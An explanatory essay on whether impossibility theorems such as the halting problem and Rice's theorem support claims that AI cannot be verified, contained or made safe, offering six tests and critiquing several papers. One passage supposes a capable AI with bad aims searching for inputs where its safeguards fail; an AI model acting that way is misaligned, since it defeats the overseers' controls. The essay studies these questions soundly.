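# When impossibility theorems do and do not support claims about AI safety

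## What an impossibility theorem says and how it enters arguments about AI

An impossibility theorem is a proved statement that no object of a given kind has a given property or combination of properties. For example, no fraction equals the square root of two. No algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether that program will ever stop. No rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a certain short list of reasonable conditions.

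People often cite impossibility theorems to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, that language models will always make things up, that no algorithm can be fair, or that human-level AI will never exist. The theorems are mostly correct, and some of the arguments are sound. The others fail because they wrongly move from a statement about all programs, or all possible data, to a statement about one neural network that learned from particular data.

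### Hypotheses and conclusions

Every theorem has hypotheses, the conditions it assumes, and a conclusion, which the proof derives from them. If a hypothesis fails in some situation, the theorem is still true but gives no information about that situation. For example, one theorem has the hypothesis that a number is a ratio of two whole numbers and the conclusion that its square is not exactly two. The theorem doesn't prevent someone with a ruler and compass from drawing a length of exactly the square root of two, as the diagonal of a square with sides of length one, because a length need not be a ratio of whole numbers. It does apply to an engineer who calculates with fractions, but the engineer can use 1.41421356, whose square differs from two by less than 0.00000001, an error too small to matter when building a bridge.

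### The halting problem

The standard model for impossibility proofs about computers is the halting problem. Some programs finish their work and stop, while others fall into a loop and run until somebody switches off the machine. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no algorithm sorts every program correctly into these two groups. Turing explained the proof to the computer scientist Christopher Strachey in a railway carriage in 1953, and Strachey promptly forgot the details. The version that Strachey (1965) later published, in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, takes only a few lines:

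1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker, T. Given the text of any program, T always finishes, and it returns "stops" if the program would stop when run and "loops" if it would run forever.
2. Write a new program, P, with T as a component. P runs T on P's own text. If T returns "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If T returns "loops", P stops at once.
3. Now give P to T. If T returns "stops", then P loops and T is wrong. If T returns "loops", then P stops and T is wrong again.
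4. T had to return one or the other, so T is wrong about P. This contradicts the supposition in step 1, and so no such T exists.

The circularity in step 2 is harmless because programmers have standard ways of giving a program access to its own text. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this one undecidable because no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time.

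A proof of this shape is a diagonal argument. It builds a case that runs the procedure under test on the case itself and then does the opposite of the procedure's answer. The name comes from Georg Cantor, who in 1891 used the idea on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Any list of such sequences can be written as the rows of a table. Flipping each digit on the diagonal (the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second, and so on) gives a sequence that differs from every row in at least one place, so it is not on the list. Similarly, P is built to contradict T's answer about P, just as the flipped diagonal is built to differ from each row.

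The proof uses every assumption about T in step 1, namely that T always finishes, always gives one of two answers, and is right about all programs, including those that contain T. If T can abstain, either by giving no verdict or by returning "don't know", step 3 no longer shows that T makes an error. T can abstain on P, and whatever P then does, T has not given a false answer.

### Every case, most cases, this case

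The order of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", can change the meaning of a statement. The halting theorem is that for every checker there is some program on which it fails. This is easily mistaken for two stronger claims that do not follow from it: that there is some program on which every checker fails, and that every checker fails on most programs.

No single program defeats every checker. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, gives a short proof. Suppose a checker is never wrong but sometimes abstains, and that it abstains on a program I. A second checker can return a stored right answer for I and run the first checker on everything else. By Turing's proof, the second checker still has a hard case of its own, and the patching can go on forever, so every checker has infinitely many hard cases. The argument shows that a correct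 patch exists but not how to find it, so it doesn't help someone who does not know the right answer for I. It does mean that nobody can cite the halting theorem as proof that one particular program's behaviour is beyond analysis.

How often checkers fail is a separate question, and the answer depends on small details. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) presents an algorithm that decides halting for a share of programs approaching 100% as the programs grow. The result is for one common model of a computer, a machine that reads and writes along a tape with one end. A program picked at random moves the machine's head about like a random walk, and the head nearly always runs off the end of the tape before the program repeats a state. The algorithm can detect this by simulating a program with n states for only n steps. The proof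 does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions.

Valmari's survey of such results also contains contrary examples. In programming languages that let a program end with a block of raw data, no checker can reduce its share of hard cases below a fixed positive level once programs are large enough. Valmari also invents a variant of C++ in which a program stops immediately unless its first half consists of blank spaces. Almost all programs in this variant stop immediately, so a trivial checker fails on a vanishing share of them, however hard the rest are to check.

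Not much can be inferred from these shares about the programs that people write, so the evidence for those has to come from testing. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each would stop on all inputs. The scoring penalised overconfidence: a correct "terminates" earned two points, a wrong one lost 32, and "unknown" scored zero. With a rule that turned any disagreement among ten sampled answers into "unknown", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, would have come second and third among the competition's specialised tools. The models were much weaker at proof. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it gave a valid demonstration only about 41% of the time. These results show that an undecidable problem can have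 many manageable cases, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because a competition set is not a random sample of the world's software.

In 2011, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, suggested that most real programs that stop do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think up deep ones.

A claim about every case is in effect a claim about the worst case, the input or program on which a procedure does worst, however rare. P is a worst case constructed specifically for T. An attacker will look for the worst case, but it may never come up in ordinary use.

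### What a trained system is

The "AI" in these arguments is now usually a system made up of a neural network and the tools and software its operators deploy with it. The network's weights are a very large but finite collection of numbers set by training, and they usually stay fixed while the system is in use.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Because the same question can get different answers, Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers for each program.

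The network can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A Markov chain is a random process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly V^K states, one for each text that fits in the window. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out as a new one comes in. The number of states is finite but enormous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for a 2026 model, lists a window of one million tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of the possible texts are gibberish. If only b tokens can sensibly follow a given one, there are about V × b^(K−1) sensible texts, far fewer than V^K but still far too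 many to list.

Training starts from some setting of the weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples, until the developers decide to stop. The resulting network has a low error on the data, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best possible network, or the one its developers would have picked if they could have seen them all. The examples also cover only a tiny fraction of the texts the model could receive, so it has to generalise on almost all of them. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues compare about 5 × 10^11 training tokens with some 10^9632 transitions to which the model has to assign a probability.

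Whether the theorems about computation apply to such a system depends on what one counts as part of it. Schuurmans (2023) notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model with a bounded input and no randomness is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Questions about halting are decidable in principle for such machines. Schuurmans then connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. A simple loop fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, and stored whatever values the model's output assigned. Without any change to the model's weights, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reaches the same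 result without the external memory, provided that the model's output can run past its context window and be fed back as input later.

Commercial agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, fall on the more powerful side of this line. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can install and test software, and that in OpenAI's coding tool it can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones. Such agents also write programs in ordinary programming languages, and the halting theorem is about programs in those languages. A real computer has finite memory, so even here the theorem describes an idealisation.

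### From theorem to claim

Arguments from an impossibility theorem to a conclusion about AI have three parts. The first is a theorem that, under certain hypotheses, nothing of kind X has property Y. The second is a claim that this AI system, or any AI system, cannot be safe, or fair, or intelligent. The third is a linking premise that the real system meets the hypotheses and that the theorem's formal terms mean what the claim's ordinary words mean. The linking premise is not mathematical, so checking the proof cannot establish it. It can fail in several ways, which six tests can reveal.

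In a 2024 paper, for example, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim that creating AI with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time needed becomes impractically long as the problem gets larger. Their proof starts from a task already known to be intractable. The task is to decide, from samples of labelled data, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. They then argue that a method for learning human behaviour from examples would also solve this task, so no efficient method of this kind can exist.

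Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in what the proof assumes about the data. The proof needs a method that learns from any data a computer can efficiently generate, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. But the claim is about data on what people do in various situations, which are highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, mostly obey the rules of chess. If "data" is read in the wider sense, the proof can work, but then it shows that some patterns that look learnable can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

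Guerzhoy also applies the argument to image classification. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being about humans, so one can substitute ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them. Machines learned to do so in 2012, so this conclusion is false even though the mathematics is the same. Guerzhoy does not infer that human behaviour is learnable, only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown the opposite. That seems right, because a proof about arbitrary data does not settle the question for human data.

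### Who uses the theorems

Van Rooij and colleagues are among the writers who think advanced AI cannot be built, at least by present methods. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that it is impossible in practice with today's mathematical techniques, and do not rule out other kinds of theory.

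Other writers assume that powerful AI can be built and use impossibility theorems to conclude that nobody can make it safe. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims, in five "pillars of impossibility", that developers cannot find, check, learn or store a safe system, and that further training makes matters worse. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes further and declares whole research programmes dead, including constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), debate (having models argue opposite sides before a judge), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and automated verification.

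The paper dismisses the first two of these because, it says, they require "universal approximation", the ability to approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. But that ability belongs to a family of networks with no limit on their size. A trained system is one network from that family, with fixed weights, and it computes one function. Constitutional AI may still need something that the theorem forbids, but showing this would take a separate argument, which the paper does not give.

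The computer scientists Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy draw less sweeping conclusions in a 2021 survey, which sorts the impossibility theorems that bear on AI by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Strachey's proof is a plain case of deduction, since he assumes that the thing he wants to rule out exists and derives a contradiction. Arguments from indistinguishability usually start with two situations that look the same to an observer but call for different responses. Induction ordinarily means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In a trade-off, each of several good properties is attainable, but not all of them together. Intractability concerns tasks that an algorithm could do in principle, but only with more computing resources than anyone has.

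Brcic and Yampolskiy see the theorems as guidelines and warnings for researchers in AI safety and policy. They suggest treating the theorems as constraints that any solution has to satisfy, without committing in advance to one solution. A designer can then check which hypothesis of which theorem a proposed safety method avoids, and be suspicious if it avoids none. They conclude that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security, which leaves open how close to 100% one can get. They also found that some theorems are too specific to be of much use, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

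## Six tests for applying a theorem to a trained system

Physicists have argued over impossibility theorems, which they call no-go theorems, for much longer than AI researchers have. Some of these theorems halted research for years, until somebody found that one of the assumptions was unnecessary. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, uses this history to identify the parts of such a theorem, starting with a goal, such as finding a certain kind of theory. The proof shows that the goal conflicts with some physical assumptions. This result depends on the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions and on the framework of the proof, which may be an established theory, a simplified model or pure mathematics. Sometimes the goal can be reached, but only by contradicting background facts that physicists are unwilling to give up.

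The proof alone doesn't show which of these must be given up. Physicists have often given up the goal, because everything else seemed well established, and Dardashti thinks they did so too quickly. He focuses on the mathematical structures, because experiments can support a physical assumption but can rarely show that a more general piece of mathematics wouldn't work equally well. He advises treating a new no-go theorem as a list of things to try changing. It becomes good evidence that the goal is out of reach only as those attempts fail. He supports this with several theorems that physicists later found ways around, but those are selected cases. Other theorems have held, including John Bell's 1964 proof that distant particles can't match all the predictions of quantum mechanics merely by carrying instructions from their common source.

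Arguments about AI have the same structure, with "a safe system" or "a fair algorithm" as the goal. The six tests below check different parts of the linking premise. If an argument fails any of them, its inference does not hold as stated, though a weaker version may.

### The membership test

The membership test is whether the real system belongs to the class that the theorem covers. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no information about it, even if the proof is sound. Hypotheses that the author lists are fairly easy to check, but an author can also assume something without noticing.

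In the 1960s, physicists hoped to merge two kinds of symmetry into one larger structure. The first kind concerns space and time, such as the fact that an experiment gives the same result after it is moved or rotated. The second concerns types of particle, such as the fact that swapping protons for neutrons makes almost no difference to the strong nuclear force. Physicists wanted to merge them partly to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and partly to put particles with different spins into a single family. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula ended most of this work in 1967 by proving that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can exist side by side but cannot mix. One of the conditions was that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass.

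Coleman and Mandula, like everyone else at the time, represented symmetries by Lie algebras, and this assumption, which was not among the five, was the one that mattered. A Lie algebra combines two operations A and B by taking AB − BA, the difference between doing them in one order and in the other. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1950s of a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which uses the sum AB + BA for some pairs of operations. In the early 1970s three groups of physicists used this structure without realising it, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. One group wanted to describe the neutrino, and another was extending a model from string theory. The result, supersymmetry, mixes the two sorts of symmetry. According to Dardashti, none of the groups' first papers referred to Coleman and Mandula. The Coleman-Mandula theorem is still true of Lie algebras, and whether supersymmetry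 occurs in nature is a separate question for experiments.

For a trained system, the test is whether the network and its software satisfy each of the theorem's hypotheses. Common hypotheses include unlimited memory, unlimited size, arbitrary data, and training that finds the best possible network.

### The meaning test

The meaning test checks whether the formal property in the theorem is the one that the informal claim is about. If it isn't, the inference from the theorem to the claim fails, even if the system satisfies every hypothesis.

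Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about each particle that determine every result in advance, so the probabilities reflect only people's ignorance of those facts. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann derived from four assumptions that no state determines every result in advance, and for about thirty years physicists generally considered the question settled.

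One of the four assumptions is that the average result for the quantity R + S equals the average for R plus the average for S, even when no experiment can measure R and S together. Ordinary quantum states satisfy this. In a hidden state, however, every quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so the values themselves would have to add. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, gives the standard example. Measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular axes yields +1 or −1 in suitable units. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of these two spin components yields +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. Two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2, so no hidden state can satisfy the assumption.

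The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that hidden states don't have to satisfy this assumption. Bell, who did not know of her work, made the same objection in 1966. Measuring the sum takes a third experiment with its own apparatus, so its result need not equal the sum of the results the other two experiments would have given. Only the averages over many hidden states have to add, and they can do so even when the individual values don't. For example, if each of the three quantities takes its positive and its negative value equally often, all three averages are zero. Mermin and Schack (2018) endorse the objection in *Homer nodded* and quote Hermann's verdict that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption".

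Bub thinks that Bell misread von Neumann. He reads the rule for averages as a definition of "sum" for two quantities that nobody can measure together, and a definition can't be false. On this reading, the proof excludes only theories whose hidden states give definite values to the quantities that quantum mechanics describes, related as quantum mechanics relates them. The physicist David Bohm's 1952 theory is not of this type. In it, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, but measuring its momentum still gives a nonzero value because the measurement changes the wave that guides the particle. Dennis Dieks argues similarly in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every hidden-variable theory. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule for averages is a real claim that can fail for hidden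 states.

Mermin and Schack seem to have the stronger argument, because a second definition is available and von Neumann gave no reason for extending the rule to hidden states. But the dispute is about what von Neumann meant, and on either reading the theorem doesn't support the ordinary claim that no hidden-variable theory is possible. The same problem can arise with words such as "safe" and "harmful", because a theorem needs an exact definition and these words have none in ordinary use.

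### The quantifier test

Many impossibility theorems show only that at least one case goes wrong. The quantifier test involves checking whether this matters for the cases the system will face, and who chooses those cases.

Airlines, refineries and factories often need to find the cheapest or most profitable plan that respects many limits on fuel, staff or materials. When all the costs and limits are simple sums, the possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is always a best plan. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's version of the method visits every corner. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, so with 50 variables the method takes about a million billion steps. Yet companies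 had been using it successfully for decades, and on their problems the number of steps was usually a small multiple of the number of limits.

Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng first presented in 2001, partly explains the difference. They showed that after changing every number in any problem, even the squashed cube, by a small random amount, the expected number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the changes. Bad problems are therefore rare even near other bad problems, and somebody whose figures contain measurement error is unlikely to hit one. The explanation is partial because the proof covers one variant of the method, and real problems contain many exact zeros that random changes would destroy.

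The explanation also depends on nobody choosing the numbers deliberately. When an opponent chooses the input, the worst case is the right case to study, however rare it is among random inputs. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes roughly n log n steps for a typical list of n items but about n² for certain orders. Somebody who wants to overload a website that uses a simple version of Quicksort can send it lists in those orders. Programs usually defend against this by making some of their choices at random, so that no order is reliably slow. Lock-makers, cryptographers and tax authorities often face opponents of this sort too, so a method that works on nearly every input is not enough for them.

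Whether a theorem applies also depends on what the opponent can choose. Someone who types questions into an AI system chooses the input but not the network's weights. Applying a theorem about the worst possible network therefore requires a further reason, such as the possibility that somebody tampered with the training.

### The tolerance test

The tolerance test is whether the conclusion still holds when we relax "perfect" or "always" to allow a small error or abstention. Requiring perfection often makes a theorem easier to state and prove, but people who build things seldom need perfection.

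In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a theorem about computers that have to agree on something, such as whether a payment went through. In a simple version, each computer starts with a vote of yes or no, and a unanimous vote has to win. The computers exchange messages, which always arrive but may take any length of time, and one computer may crash. No fixed procedure can guarantee both that the computers never reach different decisions and that the working ones eventually decide. The root difficulty is that the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

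The proof calls a situation "open" if the group could still end up with either answer, and it has two steps:

1. Some starting position is open. Suppose instead that every one leads to a fixed answer. Line up the starting positions from all-no to all-yes, changing one computer's vote at a time. Somewhere along the line the answer switches between two neighbours, which differ in a single computer's vote. If that computer crashes at once, the others see the same thing in both positions and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
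2. From any open situation, and for any message still on its way, some sequence of events delivers that message and leaves the situation open. By repeating this, an unlucky pattern of delays can deliver every message and still keep the group undecided forever.

Groups of computers in banks and data centres nevertheless reach agreement routinely, because their designers dropped one or another of the theorem's hypotheses. Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983 that if the computers may toss coins, they reach a decision with probability 1, although an endless run is still conceivable. Two widely used procedures, Paxos and Raft, rely on timing instead. They never let two computers decide differently, and they reach a decision once messages have been arriving promptly for long enough. They can stall when the network is unreliable, but for a payment a delay is usually better than two conflicting records.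 An engineer can infer from the theorem that some such concession is unavoidable.

### The size test

A theorem can prove that a limit exists without showing that anyone will encounter it. The size test is whether the limit matters at the sizes, rates and costs of real systems.

Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, takes an example from a proof that Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger published in 1989. Physicists prepare three particles together and send them to three distant laboratories. Each laboratory measures its particle in one of two ways, X or Y, and gets +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics predicts that whenever one laboratory picks X and the other two pick Y, the three results multiply to +1. If each particle had carried its answers from the start, the products for the three ways of picking one X and two Ys would themselves multiply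 to +1. Each particle's Y answer appears twice in this larger product and cancels, since its square is 1, so the three X answers would also have to multiply to +1. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three X results multiply to −1, and experiments have confirmed this, so the particles can't have been carrying their answers.

Many physicists consider this proof more powerful than Bell's of 1964, because Bell's needs statistics from many runs, while here a single run can in principle expose the contradiction. Cuffaro agrees if the question is what nature is like. But he imagines a man who claims that a closed box holds a quantum computer and offers three-particle results of this kind as proof. A sceptic should not be convinced, because ordinary parts can fake all of these results if one part sends another a single bit. With n particles, n − 2 bits are enough. Secret signals that arrange the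 results would be absurd as a theory of nature, but someone who builds a machine to fool visitors could include them deliberately.

Cuffaro concludes that a theorem becomes a no-go result only in relation to a question and the alternatives that count as plausible answers to it. For questions about what people can build, he takes the standard of plausibility from computer science, where an alternative is too hard if the extra resources it needs grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Some quantum results seem to meet this standard. Faking the results of a wider range of measurements on three or more particles probably takes an unlimited number of bits, so a sceptic can't dismiss those results so easily.

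### The overreach test

The last test, and the quickest to apply, is whether the same argument would rule out things known to work, such as calculators, verified software or competent people. If it would, at least one premise is false, even if nobody can yet tell which. Guerzhoy applied this test in remarking that one proof about human-like AI would also rule out machines that classify photographs.

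Von Neumann's proof, as most physicists understood it, also fails the test. Bohm's 1952 theory has hidden variables and gives the same predictions as ordinary non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Bell recalled in *Impossible Pilot Wave* that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done", and added that Louis de Broglie had put forward the essential idea in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book. Yet in 1963 the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote that von Neumann had given a rather decisive answer. Bell's 1966 paper helped because it identified the faulty assumption, which a counterexample alone does not do.

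Failing the overreach test counts against an inference but not the theorem behind it. Working databases do not refute Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem, because they don't meet its hypotheses. An argument that passes the test may still be wrong, since the only systems it wrongly rules out may be ones nobody has built yet.

### A theorem about advice that anyone can read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts from a familiar problem with chatbots. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest strategies to a user who said they planned to make a coworker unhappy, but when a user suspected a coworker of such a plan and asked what to expect, it listed tactics that would be just as useful to a bully. The paper investigates whether a capable enough AI could always find advice that helps only the honest user.

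The model is a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side's best strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among its moves. The AI can't tell the players apart, so both read its advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that if the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every game, it also lets the attacker work out his in every game. The proof relies on the attacker being able to derive his best strategy from hers. Once he knows her strategy, he can see which of his moves do best against it. His best strategy uses only those moves, and he finds their probabilities by solving a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that he can solve such equations and compute anything the defender can.

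In one of the paper's examples, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites. The attacker strikes one site with a force equal to half the guards' total strength. A tie at the left site is decided at random, and the defender wins a tie at the right site. The attacker should strike left two times in three if the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength, and one time in two if they can't. With many guards, finding out whether an equal split exists can take impractically long. The defender's best plan includes an equal split whenever there is one, so anyone who reads the plan can tell whether one exists.

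This theorem does well on the quantifier test, because the attacker chooses what to ask and can copy any question an honest user would send. How it does on the membership test depends on the product. Companies already restrict some models to vetted customers, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would, though Mattsson and colleagues point out that attackers can fake a history. The main version of the theorem does less well on the size test. It matters only if the attacker can solve linear equations but can't find his best strategy unaided, and ordinary computers do both quickly for games of moderate size (the simplex method is one way to find the strategy). The example with the guards avoids this weakness, since no known method solves every problem of that kind efficiently.

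The meaning of "harm" also needs care. In the theorem, advice counts as maximally harmful if the attacker can always compute his best strategy. But a defender who plays her own best strategy is guaranteed a certain average result however much the attacker knows. She loses only the extra she might have gained from an ignorant attacker. The advice can do more damage to other defenders, who don't follow it.

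Mattsson and colleagues also show that partial advice can avoid the trade-off. In a second model, the AI knows which of four equally likely situations the players are in. In two of them this knowledge would help only the defender, and in the other two only the attacker. With no advice, or with full disclosure, each side wins half the time on average. If the AI names the situation only when that helps the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time on average. So the theorem supports only the claim that an AI will sometimes help attackers if it can't tell who is asking and always gives complete answers. The paper checks each condition to see whether a developer could relax it, much as Dardashti recommends.

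### The claim that safe systems have zero volume

*The Alignment Trap* draws a much stronger conclusion, that training can't find a safe network and that a search for one would need a computer larger than the known universe. It bases this on the first of its five "pillars", a theorem that the set of safe networks has zero volume in the space of possible weights.

A target with zero volume can still be easy to come close to. A coin's bias is its probability of landing heads, a number between 0 and 1. Exact fairness is a single point on that line, and a point has no length, so a bias drawn at random would have zero chance of being exactly one half. But the biases between 0.49 and 0.51 take up 2% of the line, so the zero-volume result fails the tolerance test because it no longer holds once a small error is allowed. Volume is also a poor guide to how often a process designed to hit a target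 will succeed. Far more than 2% of real coins are nearly fair, because a mint stamps flat, nearly symmetrical discs instead of drawing the bias at random.

*The Alignment Trap* tries to allow for tolerance. It counts a network as safe if its safety margin, roughly the distance between an input and the point where the network's decision changes, is at least some amount ε. The proof adjusts a safe network's weights in the direction that reduces the margin, and the paper states that an arbitrarily small adjustment can bring the margin below ε. That is true only if the margin was exactly ε before the adjustment. The paper also states, in the same proof, that the margin changes continuously with the weights. So if a network has a margin of 2ε, all networks with sufficiently similar weights are also safe, and they fill a small ball with a positive volume. The theorem is therefore false if even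 one network has a margin greater than ε.

The paper's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 simple policies with random settings, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 0.01. The paper presents this as support for the theorem, but 186 of the policies were safe, or about one in 270, so a random search would usually find one within a few hundred attempts. Safe settings may be far scarcer in a network with billions of weights, but that would need separate evidence.

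Another pillar contains a sounder theorem. Deciding whether a network avoids failure on every input is coNP-complete. A failure is easy to confirm once somebody finds it, but nobody knows an efficient general way to confirm that there is none. For a network with m yes-or-no inputs, the proof also covers permitted failure rates below 2^−m. The paper calls for a failure rate of one in a billion in high-impact systems and claims that verifying this rate is hard for any sufficiently complex system. But the 2^−m limit falls as m grows, and one in a billion is about 2^−30, so the proof doesn't cover that rate for networks with 30 or more inputs.

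The paper defends its focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI with bad aims will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a network, but the proof is about the worst network, which is constructed from a logical formula in a way that developers don't ordinarily build networks.

### What a proof checker certifies

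*The Alignment Trap* states that its main theorems are being checked in Lean, a proof checker. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and Lean verifies that each step follows from what came before. This would be useful here because Lean would reject the faulty step about margins. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem almost certainly follows from the definitions and assumptions as written.

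Lean does not check whether those assumptions are true of a real system. Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* is that a typical training run will never reach the set of perfectly safe networks. Its proof relies on three axioms. One is that the set is extremely thin, with a dimension more than one below that of the whole space of weights. Another is that typical training paths miss sets that thin. The conclusion follows almost at once from these axioms, and the proof would pass a check in Lean. The only doubt is about the linking premise, which is that the axioms are true of real networks and real training.

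Formal proof makes hypotheses easier to find. A Lean version of the Coleman-Mandula theorem would have to contain the term "Lie algebra" or an equivalent definition, because Lean proofs must state every assumption. A reader could then see the assumption, though the file wouldn't mark it as the one to question. Von Neumann's proof would probably have passed Lean's checks, since Hermann and Bell found no error in the derivation. They found the fault by asking what it means experimentally to add two quantities that can't be measured together.

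## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and the claim that AI cannot be verified

Lean checks proofs that somebody has already written. A more ambitious tool would take the code of any AI system and work out by itself whether the system is safe. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out such a tool, at least if it has to be right about every program. Most arguments that nobody can verify AI rest on this theorem or on the halting problem, from which the theorem follows.

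### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about the behaviour of programs, not their code. A property is behavioural (the usual term is "semantic") if any two programs that respond identically to every input either both have it or both lack it, counting running forever without answering as a response. "Answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2" is a behavioural property, and "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. The theorem is that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has the property.

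The proof shows that a checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. With the arithmetic example, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker C decides, for every program, whether it answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2. A program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. A working calculator, G, has it.
2. Take any program A and write a new program B. Whatever its input, B first runs A. If A stops, B then behaves exactly like G.
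3. If A stops, B has the property. If A runs forever, B never answers anything, so it lacks the property.
4. C's verdict on B therefore reveals whether A stops. No algorithm can determine this for every A, so C cannot exist.

If the endless program has the property, as it does with "never prints the password", the proof uses a G that lacks it and swaps the verdicts. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on which property is chosen, so the theorem covers "safe" once someone defines it in terms of behaviour.

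Rice's theorem, like the halting theorem, applies only to a checker that has to cover all programs, always finish and never abstain. It also does not apply to properties of the program's text, which can guarantee good behaviour. If a programming language has only one instruction for deleting files, a program without that instruction will never delete a file. Many practical checkers inspect the text in this way, and they reject some harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

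### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application to AI. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper defines a superintelligence as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise.

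The proof uses a program that runs another program, T, in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people. Running T harms nobody, so the whole program is harmful exactly when T stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is harmful could therefore solve the halting problem.

This result is about all programs, so Alfonseca and colleagues need further assumptions to apply it to a superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) can include any such program, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence. They concede that approximate methods exist for other undecidable problems, so in the best case the error rate would be arbitrarily small but above zero. The paper's first version (2016) has the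 same proof without this concession. IMDEA Networks, one author's institute, also omitted this concession from its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, and reported that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible".

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the following month. The response mainly argues that engineers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have proved an entire operating system correct. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

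Even a single fixed program can be as hard to predict as all programs together if it runs whatever program it receives. For example, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the software that runs Python code will stop. The added assumption is meant to make a superintelligence this kind of program.

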